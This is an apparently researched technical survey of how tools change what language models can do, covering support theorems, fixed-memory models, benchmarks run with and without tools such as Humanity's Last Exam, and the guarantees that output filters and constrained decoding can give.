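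where $\gamma$ is the share of deliberate exploration and $\beta$ the strength of the reward. They take this to mean that replies outside the empirical support stay negligible unless $\gamma$ or $\tau$ is large. But $\delta$ matters just as much. With $\tau = 10^{-4}$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last bracket is about 0.14, so the bound does not exclude a rise from one in ten thousand to 14%, even with no exploration and a very weak reward. The bound is loose, but a direct calculation shows that the same $\delta$ does allow such a reply to reach about 0.37%, or 37 times its starting probability.

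The current version of the paper includes a calculation that points the other way. If a model's correct replies have a total probability of $c$, an idealised reward-weighted update raises it to

$$\frac{e^{\beta}c}{1-c+e^{\beta}c}.$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $\beta = \ln 9$, the probability of a correct reply rises from 10% to 50%. Training without tools can therefore also bring answers above a threshold, but not a string that the model can only guess. Raising the probability of a correct 256-bit guess to 50% would need a $\beta$ of about 177, and in practice the model would never write the correct string during training, so the checker would have nothing to reward.

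### Answers that a model can only guess

Lin and Xu compare a language model on its own, with distribution $q$, to the same model with a deterministic tool, with distribution $p$. Their theorem is that for some threshold $\varepsilon$ and some family of problems, the tool strictly enlarges the empirical support:

$$\mathrm{supp}_\varepsilon(q) \subset \mathrm{supp}_\varepsilon(p).$$

To show that the tool adds something, they use a random oracle, whose answers nobody can work out without querying it. Suppose a problem requires the oracle's $m$-bit answer. The model with the tool gets it by making a call, but the text-only model has to guess all $m$ bits. For a reply $y^*$ that contains the right answer, this gives

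$$q(y^* \mid x) = 2^{-m}\, p(y^* \mid x).$$

If the model with the tool writes $y^*$ with probability 0.9 and the answer has 20 bits, the text-only model writes it with probability about $9 \times 10^{-7}$. A threshold of $10^{-4}$ lies between the two. The equation holds only on average over all possible oracles, because a particular model might happen to assign the right string a higher probability.

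With ordinary softmax sampling, the correct string is already in the plain support, so the tool does not enlarge that support, although Lin and Xu also conclude from this proof that it does. The tool raises a set of outputs above a threshold.

The other half of the proof is meant to show that adding a tool removes no outputs. Lin and Xu argue that a model with a tool can always choose not to call it, so it can still write anything the text-only model can. This shows that the probability of each of those outputs stays above zero, but not that it stays above $\varepsilon$. Suppose a model answers a simple question with a plain-text reply 60% of the time. If a prompt tells it about a calculator, it might use the calculator for half of those answers, reducing the probability of the plain-text reply to 30%. If $\varepsilon$ is 50%, the tool has removed that reply from the empirical support.

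The theorem is sound if both systems use exactly the same model and prompt, and the comparison leaves out replies that contain a wrong tool result. A reply without a tool call then has the same probability in both systems. A reply that contains a call and its true result is at least as likely with the tool, because the software inserts the result and the model doesn't have to predict it. Replies with a wrong result have to be left out because a text-only model can invent one, but a correct tool never returns it, so such a reply has zero probability with the tool.

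Another difficulty is that the definition applies to whole replies. If a model writes 1,000 tokens and each has a probability of 99%, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.004%. This is below a threshold of $10^{-4}$ even if the model reaches the same correct answer every time. It makes more sense to add up the probabilities of all replies that end in the same final answer and apply the threshold to the total. The random-oracle argument still works in that form, since reasoning cannot raise the text-only model's average chance of answering correctly above $2^{-m}$.

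A random oracle resembles a search engine more than a calculator, because nobody can work out the text of a web page published this morning by reasoning alone. In an appendix, Lin and Xu extend their argument to search and note that the results may vary from call to call. The chance that a text-only model reproduces a search result falls exponentially with the number of unpredictable bits the result contains. For a calculation, the model can instead write out the steps.

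### Doing the computation in writing

Most current language models are *transformers*, which can look back at everything in their context, including their own earlier output, so they can work through a problem step by step in their reply. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers can in principle solve any computationally tractable problem this way. If so, every tractable problem that a transformer can solve using a code interpreter without outside data is one it could in principle solve by writing out the steps itself.

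The reply to this objection is that writing out a computation takes too many tokens. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* that proofs that transformers have unlimited computing power typically assume unlimited numerical precision or intermediate work that grows with the problem. Lin and Xu prove a theorem relating the amount of that work to feasible support.

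They treat two replies as the same strategy if they solve the same problem with the same core algorithm. A strategy $[y]$ is in the feasible support of a model $M$ under a budget of $B$ tokens if at least one version of it fits:

$$\exists\, y' \in [y]: \quad M(y' \mid x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{cost}(y') \le B.$$

As printed, the theorem states that for any non-trivial class of algorithmic problems, there is a problem size at which tools strictly enlarge the feasible support for every budget. This can't be right, because a large enough budget can fit the written-out strategy for any problem of fixed size. The proof supports a weaker statement, in which the problem size depends on the budget. For every budget, there is a problem size beyond which the written-out strategy no longer fits but a program still does.

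For example, suppose a strategy checks the numbers from 1 to $N$ one by one, and each check takes ten tokens to write out. A budget of 16,384 tokens, the maximum length of a reply in Lin and Xu's experiments, allows about 1,600 checks, and a million tokens allow 100,000. A Python loop that runs the same checks takes a few dozen tokens and gets longer only when $N$ has more digits. For $N = 1{,}000$, the written-out checks and the loop both fit into 16,384 tokens, so the tool adds nothing to the feasible support.

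The theorem concerns the length of a solution, not whether a model would find it. The definition of feasible support requires only a positive probability, so under softmax a model with random weights has the same feasible support as a trained one. A more realistic definition would require the probability to exceed a threshold. Long written calculations would be especially likely to fall below it. If a model gets each of 100,000 steps right with a probability of 99.99%, independently of the others, it completes them all correctly less than once in 20,000 attempts.

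Lin and Xu also overstate how short some solutions with tools are. They treat the programs in their examples (a loop, a system of linear equations, Fibonacci numbers and a graph search) as having constant length, but the prompt also counts towards the budget. A system of 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns has a million coefficients, and putting them all in the prompt would exceed most budgets. The description of a graph grows as fast as a written search through it. For large linear systems and graph searches, the tool therefore has an advantage only if the program can read the data from a file.

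The theorem also doesn't show that a text-only model can't find the answer. A program might add the numbers from 1 to a million with a loop whose steps would be far too long to write out. A text-only model can get the same sum in one line with the formula $N(N+1)/2$. Under Lin and Xu's definition, the formula is a different strategy from the loop, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem is more informative about computations like SHA-256, for which nobody knows a shortcut.

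### Models with a fixed amount of memory

The arguments about guessing and token use don't depend on how a model works inside. Malach and colleagues at Apple study *state-space models*, such as Mamba. These models process text one token at a time and keep only a fixed-size summary of it, so they need fewer computing resources on long texts than transformers, whose stored context grows with every token.

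Malach and colleagues describe any such model with a finite set $S$ of possible internal states and two rules. One rule computes the next state from the current state and the latest token, and the other gives the probabilities of the next token in each state. Their negative result concerns tasks where the number of plausible correct outputs grows without limit as the problems get larger, such as addition, where longer numbers have more possible sums. For a share $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, some smallest set of outputs contains the correct one for at least a share $\alpha$ of problems of size $n$. Once this set has more members than $S$, a model that only writes its reasoning makes errors on at least a share $1-\alpha$ of those problems.

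The proof is short for a model that always takes the same action in the same state. The model begins its answer in one of $|S|$ states, and that state determines everything it writes afterward, so it can give at most $|S|$ different answers. Its earlier reasoning doesn't help, because it can't look back at that reasoning and has only the summary. A model with 100 bits of memory has $2^{100}$ states, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Getting half of the sums of random 31-digit numbers right takes about $5 \times 10^{30}$ different answers, so this model must get more than half of them wrong.

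The same limit applies if the model may make only one tool call before it answers. Suppose a calculator returns the correct sum of two very long numbers. The model has to read the whole sum into its fixed-size memory before it writes the first digit of the answer, and if the sum doesn't fit, some of it is lost. With repeated calls, the model can read one digit, write it, and then read the next. The argument assumes that the model has to write the answer itself. If the calculator could save the sum in a file for the user, one call would be enough.

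Malach and colleagues also prove a positive result for repeated calls. They give the model an external memory with a pointer and four commands: read the symbol under the pointer, write a symbol there, move left and move right. This is the tape of a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer. At each step, a fixed table determines what the machine does next, based on its current state and the symbol under the pointer. The training examples write out these steps in full. Because the table is finite, a learner that memorises every entry it sees will eventually have nearly all the entries that matter. From then on, it solves problems of any greater size with a small error rate.

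The result covers every task that a Turing machine can complete, but someone must already know the algorithm and write its steps into the training data. The proof also uses a learner that only looks up matching strings. Malach and colleagues expect similar results for ordinary training methods but have not proved them.

### From 5-digit to 1,000-digit addition

To test whether real networks can do this, Malach and colleagues trained small models from scratch to add numbers of up to five digits. The models could create pointers into the text, move them one token at a time, and read the token underneath. The training examples followed the method taught in school. The model moves one pointer to the last digit of each number, reads both digits, writes their sum and the carry, and moves both pointers left. At the end, it reads its notes backwards to write the answer in the usual order.

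Mamba and an LSTM, an older type of network with fixed memory, trained on numbers of at most five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers, the longest tested, perfectly. A run counted as correct only if every step and the final answer matched the algorithm exactly. Transformers trained on the same examples failed on numbers longer than those in training.

Mamba did far worse under other training schemes. When it learned to write the answer directly, write it in reverse, or make a single calculator call, it added five-digit numbers perfectly but had little or no success with longer ones. When it had to predict the results of the read commands itself, it did poorly even on five-digit numbers.

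The theorem about memory can't explain these failures. The Mamba model had 24 layers with 1,536 channels each. Even one 16-bit number per channel would give it about 590,000 bits, enough to store any sum of numbers with up to about 177,000 digits. The models without repeated tool calls had room for the answers but didn't learn a method that worked on longer numbers. The experiment therefore shows that tools can make an algorithm easier to learn, a benefit the theorem doesn't cover.

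Results on other tasks were mixed. Each table cell shows the largest tested size at which a model got more than 5% right, followed by its accuracy at that size.

| Model | Multiplying by one digit, trained on up to 10 digits | Logic puzzles, trained on up to 10 nodes | Tower of Hanoi, trained on up to 8 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1,000 digits, 100% | 1,000 nodes, 98% | 12 discs, 49% |
| LSTM | 500 digits, 100% | 1,000 nodes, 100% | 8 discs, 100% |
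| Pythia (transformer) | 20 digits, 79% | 1,000 nodes, 5% | 8 discs, 100% |
| Mistral-style (transformer with a sliding window) | 13 digits, 25% | 500 nodes, 9% | 8 discs, 100% |

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one rod to another, and each extra disc doubles the number of moves. A solution for 12 discs took more than 385,000 tokens. To write that many tokens without an error half of the time, a model can average only about one mistake per 555,000 tokens. Mamba's 49% was the best result among ten training runs. The pointer tool doesn't shorten this task, because the model still has to write every move, whereas a short Python program could print them all.

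Malach and colleagues also tested a more realistic task, repairing a planted bug in a set of Python files. They fine-tuned Mamba and Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters on about 100,000 recorded runs from each of three coding agents. Both did well on small codebases, where Pythia was better at imitating a real coding agent. On codebases larger than those in training, Mamba stayed much more accurate than Pythia, but only if it had learned from agents that alternated between running the code and editing it. It failed when it had learned from an agent that printed every file and then made all its edits at once. Part of Mamba's advantage probably comes from the length of the test texts, since transformers such as Pythia often do worse on texts longer than those they were trained on.

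### Tools with limited and unlimited memory

The tape's unlimited length matters to the positive result. Zubić and colleagues ask which tools let a fixed-memory model compute something that no fixed-memory model could compute alone. They represent a tool as a system with a finite set $M$ of memory states that reads the input one symbol at a time and sends and receives only a finite number of different messages. They prove that a slightly larger fixed-memory model can do the same work without such a tool.

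The proof merges the two memories. If the original model has a set of states $S$, the new one keeps track of a pair $(s, m)$, where $s$ is the original model's state and $m$ the tool's. Whenever the original would send a command, the new model looks up how the tool would respond and updates both halves of the pair. This takes at most

$$\lceil \log_2 |M| \rceil + O(1)$$

extra bits of memory, where $O(1)$ stands for a constant. A tool that only records whether the input contains an odd or even number of ones has two states, so the model needs one extra bit and a constant.

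The conditions on how the tool communicates are essential. Without them, a tool with a single bit of memory could use unlimited computing power to set that bit to the answer to a problem that no computer can solve, and the model would only have to read it.

By contrast, Zubić and colleagues show that a model with a small fixed memory can imitate any Turing machine if it has an unlimited tape. The model stores the machine's current state and the last symbol it read, looks up the next step, and sends the matching write and move commands. The tape holds everything else. They describe these ingredients as classical, and their construction closely resembles the one in Malach and colleagues' proof. Zubić and colleagues add an exact count of the memory needed and a contrast with finite tools.

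A simple comparison task illustrates the difference. The model reads a string of $n$ bits, a separator and a second $n$-bit string, and must decide whether the two strings are equal. Without a tool, it needs at least $2^n$ states. If it had fewer, two different first strings would leave it in the same state. It would then give the same answer for both, even when the second string matched only one of them, so one of the answers would be wrong. With the tape, one fixed model solves the task for every $n$ by going back and forth between the strings and comparing one bit at a time.

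No real tool has an unlimited tape. A sandbox with a one-gigabyte disk has a finite number of states, so if its interface meets the conditions, a model could in theory absorb it. The model would need about 8.6 billion extra bits of memory and rules for everything the sandbox's software can do. Finite tools can therefore still be useful, but the theorem means that they only postpone the failure that Malach and colleagues proved for models without tools. After absorbing the tool, the model still has a fixed memory, and on large enough problems the number of plausible answers exceeds the model's number of states.

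Zubić and colleagues make no claims about how long these computations take or whether a model could learn them. They also do not establish the power of tools that fall between the two cases, such as counters and stacks.

### Which results apply to transformers?

Lin and Xu's arguments use only probabilities and token counts, so they apply to both transformers and fixed-memory models. The results on fixed memory cover Mamba, LSTMs and transformers in which every layer attends to a fixed-size window. They exclude ordinary transformers and hybrids of transformers and state-space models, whose memory grows with the length of the text. Zubić and colleagues list transformers with tools as a topic for future work.

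In practice, the distinction is less sharp because deployed transformers have a maximum context length. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a limit of one million tokens, the context can hold about 17.6 million bits, or 2.2 megabytes. If the software drops the oldest tokens when the context is full, the next token depends only on the tokens that remain. The system then has a fixed memory, so the counting argument applies, though only to tasks with an enormous number of possible answers. Files on a disk can extend this memory as the tape extends Mamba's.

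More memory doesn't save tokens, however. In their appendix, Lin and Xu propose informally that a text-only model can't carry out algorithms that need a very large amount of memory within a fixed token limit, but a model with external memory can if each access takes only a few tokens. But an algorithm that uses $n$ memory cells has to access each of them at least once, so for large $n$ the accesses alone exceed the limit if the model makes them one at a time. Similarly, in the addition experiment, the model needs at least 4,000 commands just to read the digits of two 1,000-digit numbers and move the pointers. If the numbers are in a file, a Python program of a few dozen tokens can add them in one call.

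## What do tests run without tools measure, and what do they miss?

The theorems prove that a tool can make an unlikely answer likely, but they don't predict how often this happens on the questions people ask. To find out, researchers give a model the same questions with and without tools and compare the scores. The difference measures the effect of the tool only if the model, its training, the token limit and the number of attempts are the same in both tests. Several well-known comparisons don't meet all these conditions.

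### Python and competition mathematics

Lin and Xu tested their theory on competition problems with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One version could run Python and the other could only write text. Each had up to 256 attempts per problem and up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The largest test set was Omni-MATH-512, the 512 hardest problems in a larger collection that software could grade reliably. The version with Python solved 420 of them at least once, and the text-only version solved 350. Of the 512 problems, 79 (15.4%) were solved only with Python and 9 (1.8%) only without it.

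Some of these gains and losses are luck. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 256. But if both versions were equally good, luck would produce about as many losses as gains, so luck can't explain a split of 79 to 9.

The version with Python also needed fewer attempts. It solved 51.3% of the problems with one attempt at each, while the text-only version needed eight attempts per problem to reach 51.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the text-only version solved 68.4%, about the same share as the version with Python solved with eight.

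The two versions do not seem to have had equal training. Lin and Xu trained one model with Python and one without on the same 10,000 problems, but in the comparison over 256 attempts they describe only the model with Python as trained and call the text-only baseline Qwen3-8B. If the baseline is the original model, the 79 gained problems reflect both the tool and the extra training. Training probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because earlier studies that Lin and Xu cite found that training without tools mainly helps when a model has few attempts.

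In one problem, the model had to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon exists. It derived an equation by reasoning, then wrote a program that checked all 10,000 pairs and found 940. Python obviously helps there. Lin and Xu also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem suited a standard algorithm, and the version with Python kept a lead of about 9% even on the least suitable problems. They conclude that the tool helps with abstract reasoning too. But extra training is a more plausible explanation for the lead on these problems than for the lead on problems that a program can solve directly.

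### A puzzle that requires exact computation

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, ran a better-matched comparison on an artificial puzzle. A hidden formula turns a row of bits into a single bit $y$. It consists of many terms, each of which equals 1 only if four particular bits in the row are all 1. The formula adds up the terms and returns 1 if the total is odd. The model receives the first $g$ terms and 32 rows with their results, and has to find the next term. The researchers choose rows in which all later terms are 0, so that

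$$y = t_1 \oplus t_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus t_g \oplus t_{g+1},$$

where $\oplus$ is addition that keeps only whether the total is odd or even.

To solve the puzzle, the model works out the known terms for each row and subtracts their contribution from $y$. This leaves the missing term's value in that row, and comparing the rows reveals the term's bits. The prompt gives one of the four bits, which leaves 220 possibilities for the other three. About half of the 255 known terms matter in any given row, so the 32 rows require about 4,000 small calculations. Each is trivial, but one mistake makes the row's value wrong.

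The table shows how often two frontier models found the next term.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, text only | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, text only | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more requests to Sol 5.6 with code failed because of overloaded servers. Even if these failures count as wrong answers, it found the term in 88% of cases.

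Koplow and colleagues tested whether writing a program helps a model only by making it think more clearly. They let two small Qwen3 models use code to solve a puzzle with 31 known terms, then gave them the next step and told them they could no longer run anything. The working program and its output stayed in the context, and the models could revise their answers three times. Their accuracy was between 0% and 0.4%, no better than guessing, so they still needed to run the program after writing it.

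A larger token budget doesn't explain the gap either. For the two small models at 31 known terms, average token use with and without tools differed by at most about 35%, and the larger model often used fewer tokens with tools.

Opus 4.8 almost always solves the puzzle with 255 known terms when it can run code, but a tester who withheld the interpreter would conclude that it can't solve it. Koplow and colleagues designed the puzzle so that its main difficulty is a long exact calculation. Other difficulties matter more in ordinary questions, so the size of the gap on this puzzle doesn't show how much code would help with them.

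### How many solved problems needed the tool?

A correct answer after a tool call doesn't show that the model needed the tool. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify the material of a glove in a photograph. The agent wrote a program that only displayed the same photograph again, then answered. A model without tools answered correctly straight away.

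Guo and colleagues studied two open agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which answer questions about images and can write Python to crop, enlarge or measure them. Instead of comparing only total scores, they compared which problems each system solved. Let $T$ be the set of problems that an agent solves with tools available. Let $F$ be the set that the same agent solves when its prompt forbids code, and $R$ the set that a separate model solves after training on similar data without tool calls. The share of tool-solved problems that at least one system also solved without tools is

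$$\frac{|T \cap (F \cup R)|}{|T|}.$$

Across 15 benchmarks, this overlap was 93.2% for DeepEyesV2 and 96.0% for Thyme.

The method makes a high overlap more likely, because a problem counts as solvable without tools if either of two systems solves it, and one of them is a different model. If we recalculate the overlap from Guo and colleagues' figures for each benchmark using only $F$, the same agent without code, it falls to about 85% for DeepEyesV2 and 91% for Thyme. But these agents had learned to answer with code, so forbidding it may have made them perform worse than they could have with suitable training.

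Easy benchmarks also raise the overlap. If two systems each solve 90% of a test, each must solve at least 89% of the problems the other solves, however differently they work. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, only 0.7% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were solved by neither alternative. The share was 25.7% on MathVision, a mathematics test on which DeepEyesV2 solved only 28% of the problems.

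Thyme's overlap shows little about the value of its tools because the model rarely used them. It solved about 16,900 problems but called a tool on only 804. In about 36 of those 804 cases, it was right and the version without tools was wrong. About 680 problems count as solved only when tools were available, so Thyme must have solved at least 640 of these without calling a tool, and the difference came from the prompt or from chance.

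DeepEyesV2 called tools on about 28,000 problems. On 9.3% of them, it was right and the same agent without code was wrong, and on 9.4% the reverse was true. The two versions' average scores would therefore be almost the same, even though nearly one in five answers changed between right and wrong. Some of these changes would also occur if the same agent were run twice.

Guo and colleagues also tested the effects of the tool call and its result separately. DeepEyesV2's score on MathVerse, another mathematics test, fell from 52.2% to 48.0% when they deleted only the result, and to 40.2% when they deleted only the call. The agent therefore depended heavily on the familiar format, so part of any drop after removing tools may come from the disrupted format rather than the missing information.

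These results cover two fairly small agents and questions whose images were already in the prompt, so they don't apply to tasks that require outside information or changes to a file. Stronger models can also benefit more from tools on the same kind of question. On CharXiv Reasoning, a test of questions about scientific charts, DeepEyesV2 scored 45.9% with tools and 46.2% without. According to *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, a wiki page, Claude Mythos 5 scored 93.5% with tools and 88.9% without, so its share of wrong answers fell by about two fifths. The two models may have used different tools, but the second result shows that tools can improve scores on this benchmark.

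### When tools lower the score

A test without tools can also overstate how well a system with tools will do. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave three models primary-school word problems, most with distracting text added. It compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with three other conditions: the format of a tool call without a tool, a tool that returned nothing useful, and a working calculator.

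| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-call format, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Tool that returns nothing useful | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

All three models did worse with the calculator than without it. Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the calling procedure a "tool-use tax" and estimate it from the drop between the second and third conditions. This drop probably overstates the loss, because a tool that returns nothing useful may confuse a model more than a working one does. But the models also had trouble using correct results. When the tool returned the right final answer whatever the model asked, GPT-4.1-mini scored only 82.2%.

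On the problems without distractors, the models lost between 16 and 40 percentage points when they used the calculator, slightly more than their average loss over all versions. These results suggest that distracting text is not the main cause, although Zhang and colleagues largely attribute this loss to it. A simpler explanation is that these models could already do the arithmetic and handled the tool-call procedure badly. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, the loss was at most 2.5 points.

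The result also depends on whether the model decides when to use the tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares three conditions: no tool, a tool call every time, and a free choice. The second condition shows whether the tool helps, while the third also tests whether the model calls the tool when it needs it. On one hard problem, Lin and Xu's model made no tool call in 4 of its 16 attempts. When they trained it to use code earlier, the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3 but accuracy barely changed, so the number of calls is a poor measure of how much the tool contributes.

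### Humanity's Last Exam

Developers often publish the scores models get with tools on the hardest question-and-answer tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) introduced this test in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* because models were already scoring above 90% on popular older ones.

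The web page *Humanity's Last Exam* summarises the test of Claude Mythos Preview, and *claude fable 5 mythos 5* gives the scores of Claude Mythos 5, so the scores of these two Anthropic models can be compared.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |

Mythos 5 ranks first without tools and Mythos Preview ranks first with them, but neither lead is conclusive because each score, based on 2,500 questions, has a standard error of about one point.

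With tools, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code. The software also condensed its context every 50,000 tokens, which let it continue for up to three million tokens in total. Because these changes were made together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from search, how much from code and how much from being able to work longer. A test with code but no internet access would measure something different from a test with both.

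Search can also let a model find leaked answers, because the questions and discussions of them are online. The testers blocked websites known to discuss the exam. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed every transcript for answers that the model seemed to have found in such sources, and the testers marked confirmed cases as wrong. This may slightly understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those questions without the leaked answer. Any leaks that the reviewer missed would overstate it. In tests without tools, a model can't look up answers, but it may still have seen them in training.

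Safeguards can also affect scores. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of one model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards against misuse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Across several benchmarks, it ranked at or near the top when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Fable 5 with this fallback at 55.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, 3.5 points below the 59.0% for Mythos 5 without tools. Differences in test conditions can be more than half as large as the gain from tools.

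### Which test answers which question?

A test without tools is the right way to measure what a model can remember or work out in writing. It is also useful for comparing two training methods, because better search results or a better interpreter can't account for the difference. And it gives a realistic estimate of how the model will perform in a product that offers no tools, or when the interpreter stops working.

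A test run without tools is a poor guide to what an agent with tools can do. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) builds its benchmark around three reasons for needing a tool: a calculation is too large, the information is beyond what the model knows, or the task needs reliable execution. Examples are, in order, computing a photograph's hash, reading a web page published this morning and copying a list of 500 numbers. A score near zero on such a task may accurately measure the text-only model and still be almost no help in predicting how the deployed system will perform.

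The choice to test with or without tools matters most for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. These tests are meant to find out how much harm someone could do with the system, and an attacker can add tools, so a low score without them is weak evidence of safety. A high score is stronger evidence of danger, because an attacker doesn't have to use tools.

Official and company guidance calls for testing models with tools. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, calls on developers who choose to sign it to test the most capable models with the tool access and surrounding software they expect in real use, and to match the resources of likely misusers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, calls for tests that approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model, using the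 most capable settings and the best available scaffolding, which is the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work.

### What a test report should state

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *operational context* for the conditions under which a system takes a test, including its settings, its tools, its limit on tokens or queries, and how testers access it. Public leaderboards often leave out some of this. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at 70.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, but marks both the evaluator and the harness (the software that ran the test) as "Not recorded". Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* points out that other leaderboards often mix scores on the full exam with those on its text-only questions.

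Test reports should describe the budget in as much detail as the tools. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model wrote 275 million tokens to complete the organisation's set of tests, while the median for comparable models was 72.8 million. Each task took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54. Someone using the same model with a one-minute limit may get much worse results.

For each condition, with and without tools, a report should therefore state at least the following:

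| Fact | Details needed |
|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the model had, and whether it had to use them or could choose |
| Permissions | What the tools could read, change and run |
| Network | Whether the tools could reach the internet, which sites the testers blocked, and how they treated leaked answers |
| Token and time budget | Limits for each attempt, including tool results and any condensing of the context |
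| Attempts | The number per question, and whether the score counts the average, any success or only success every time |
| Refusals | Whether they counted as failures or another model answered instead |

Results for individual questions would also let readers see whether a small change in the average means that the tool made little difference or that it fixed as many answers as it spoiled, as with DeepEyesV2.

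## What can a filter on a model's text guarantee once the model has tools?

An *output filter* is software that blocks or alters a model's output before it takes effect. A chatbot without tools produces only text, so a filter on its text covers everything it does. A model with tools can also run code, which returns a result and may write a file or send a message. Developers can filter the code, the result, or the file or message, and each filter gives a different guarantee.

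| What the filter inspects | What it can guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | The model never draws a listed token | Whether other tokens spell the same text |
| Decoded text | The text avoids a listed string or follows a grammar | What the text means, and what it does when it runs |
| Code in a tool call | The code stays within a restricted language | What the code will output, if the language is a general one |
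| The tool's result | The text that returns to the model passes a test | Changes that the tool has already made |
| The file or action | This file passes a test, or this action obeys a rule | Anything that the test or rule does not cover |

### Banning token numbers

The simplest filter sets a token's score to minus infinity before softmax, which makes its probability exactly zero, but the model can still write the same string with other tokens. With token 1169 ("the") banned, GPT-2 can write "t" followed by "he", or "th" followed by "e". The ban makes these spellings more likely, because softmax redistributes the banned token's probability among the rest. If "the" had a probability of 90%, banning it makes every other token ten times as likely, including "t" and "th".

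OpenAI's help page on this setting gives the example of a programmer who wants the model to avoid the word "time". The programmer has to penalise two tokens, one with a leading space and one without, and the page warns that the word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens.

Banning the pieces as well affects other words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a paper on removing overused phrases from models' writing, gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic". A ban on "cat" affects every other word that starts with that token. When Paech and colleagues used token bans against 8,000 words and phrases, the writing quality of Gemma 3 12B fell to 28 out of 100, with severe repetition and spelling errors.

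### Banning strings

A filter on the decoded text can look for the string itself. Paech and colleagues' software scans the text after each token. If a banned phrase has appeared, the software returns to the token where the phrase began, lowers that token's probability and draws again. In their tests, this removed all 8,000 patterns without harming the writing, but it slowed generation by 69% to 96%. The method can't guarantee that a banned phrase never appears, because even the strongest setting multiplies the token's probability by $10^{-10}$ instead of setting it to zero. If the sampler draws the same token again, the software lets the phrase through to avoid an endless loop.

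Before each token is drawn, a strict filter can append every candidate to the text so far and block those that would complete the banned string. If the banned string is "the", the filter blocks "e" after "th" but allows "is". Every token sequence that spells the string has to complete it at some point, so the filter blocks them all.

The guarantee covers only the listed string. When OpenAI's example discourages the word "pot", the model may write "saucepan". *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) tested a similar gap with Taboo, a game where players describe a word without using certain related words. Gemma 3 4B was given 194 Italian cards. It followed the rules on 34.0% of them when it wasn't given the forbidden words, and on 91.2% when the prompt listed them. Blocking tokens in advance raised compliance to 98.5%, but also removed some suitable words that shared a root with a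 forbidden one. Checking whole words and backtracking gave 96.4%.

Almost all the remaining failures under these two filters happened because the model wrote the target word. That breaks the rules of the game, but neither filter blocked it because the researchers had not put the target on the list of forbidden words.

### Constrained decoding

*Constrained decoding* replaces the list of forbidden strings with a formal description of all permitted texts, such as the grammar of JSON. Let $L$ be the set of permitted texts, $x$ the text so far and $b(v)$ the bytes of token $v$. At each step, the software finds the tokens that keep a permitted text within reach:

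$$A(x) = \{\,v : x\,b(v) \text{ is the beginning of some text in } L\,\}$$

It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, and it allows the end-of-text token only if $x$ is already in $L$. Any reply that the model finishes is therefore in $L$, however the text is split into tokens. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Decode-Time Grammars* that this does not guarantee that the model will finish or that the text will be correct in meaning. For example, a reply that reaches its token limit may be an incomplete JSON object.

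Companies sell this as a standard feature. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, developers can make Claude's replies match a chosen JSON format, and a strict mode does the same for the names and inputs of tool calls. If a tool for deleting files requires a text field called "path", every completed call will include one, but it may still contain the path of the wrong file.

The filter can also change which permitted texts the model favours. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that blocking tokens step by step does not in general give the same probabilities as generating freely and keeping only the permitted replies. Suppose a grammar permits two texts, "ax" and "by". A model begins with "a" 60% of the time, but then writes "x" only 1% of the time. It begins with "b" 40% of the time and always continues with "y". Among its permitted replies, "ax" makes up

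$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.01}{0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4} \approx 1.5\%.$$

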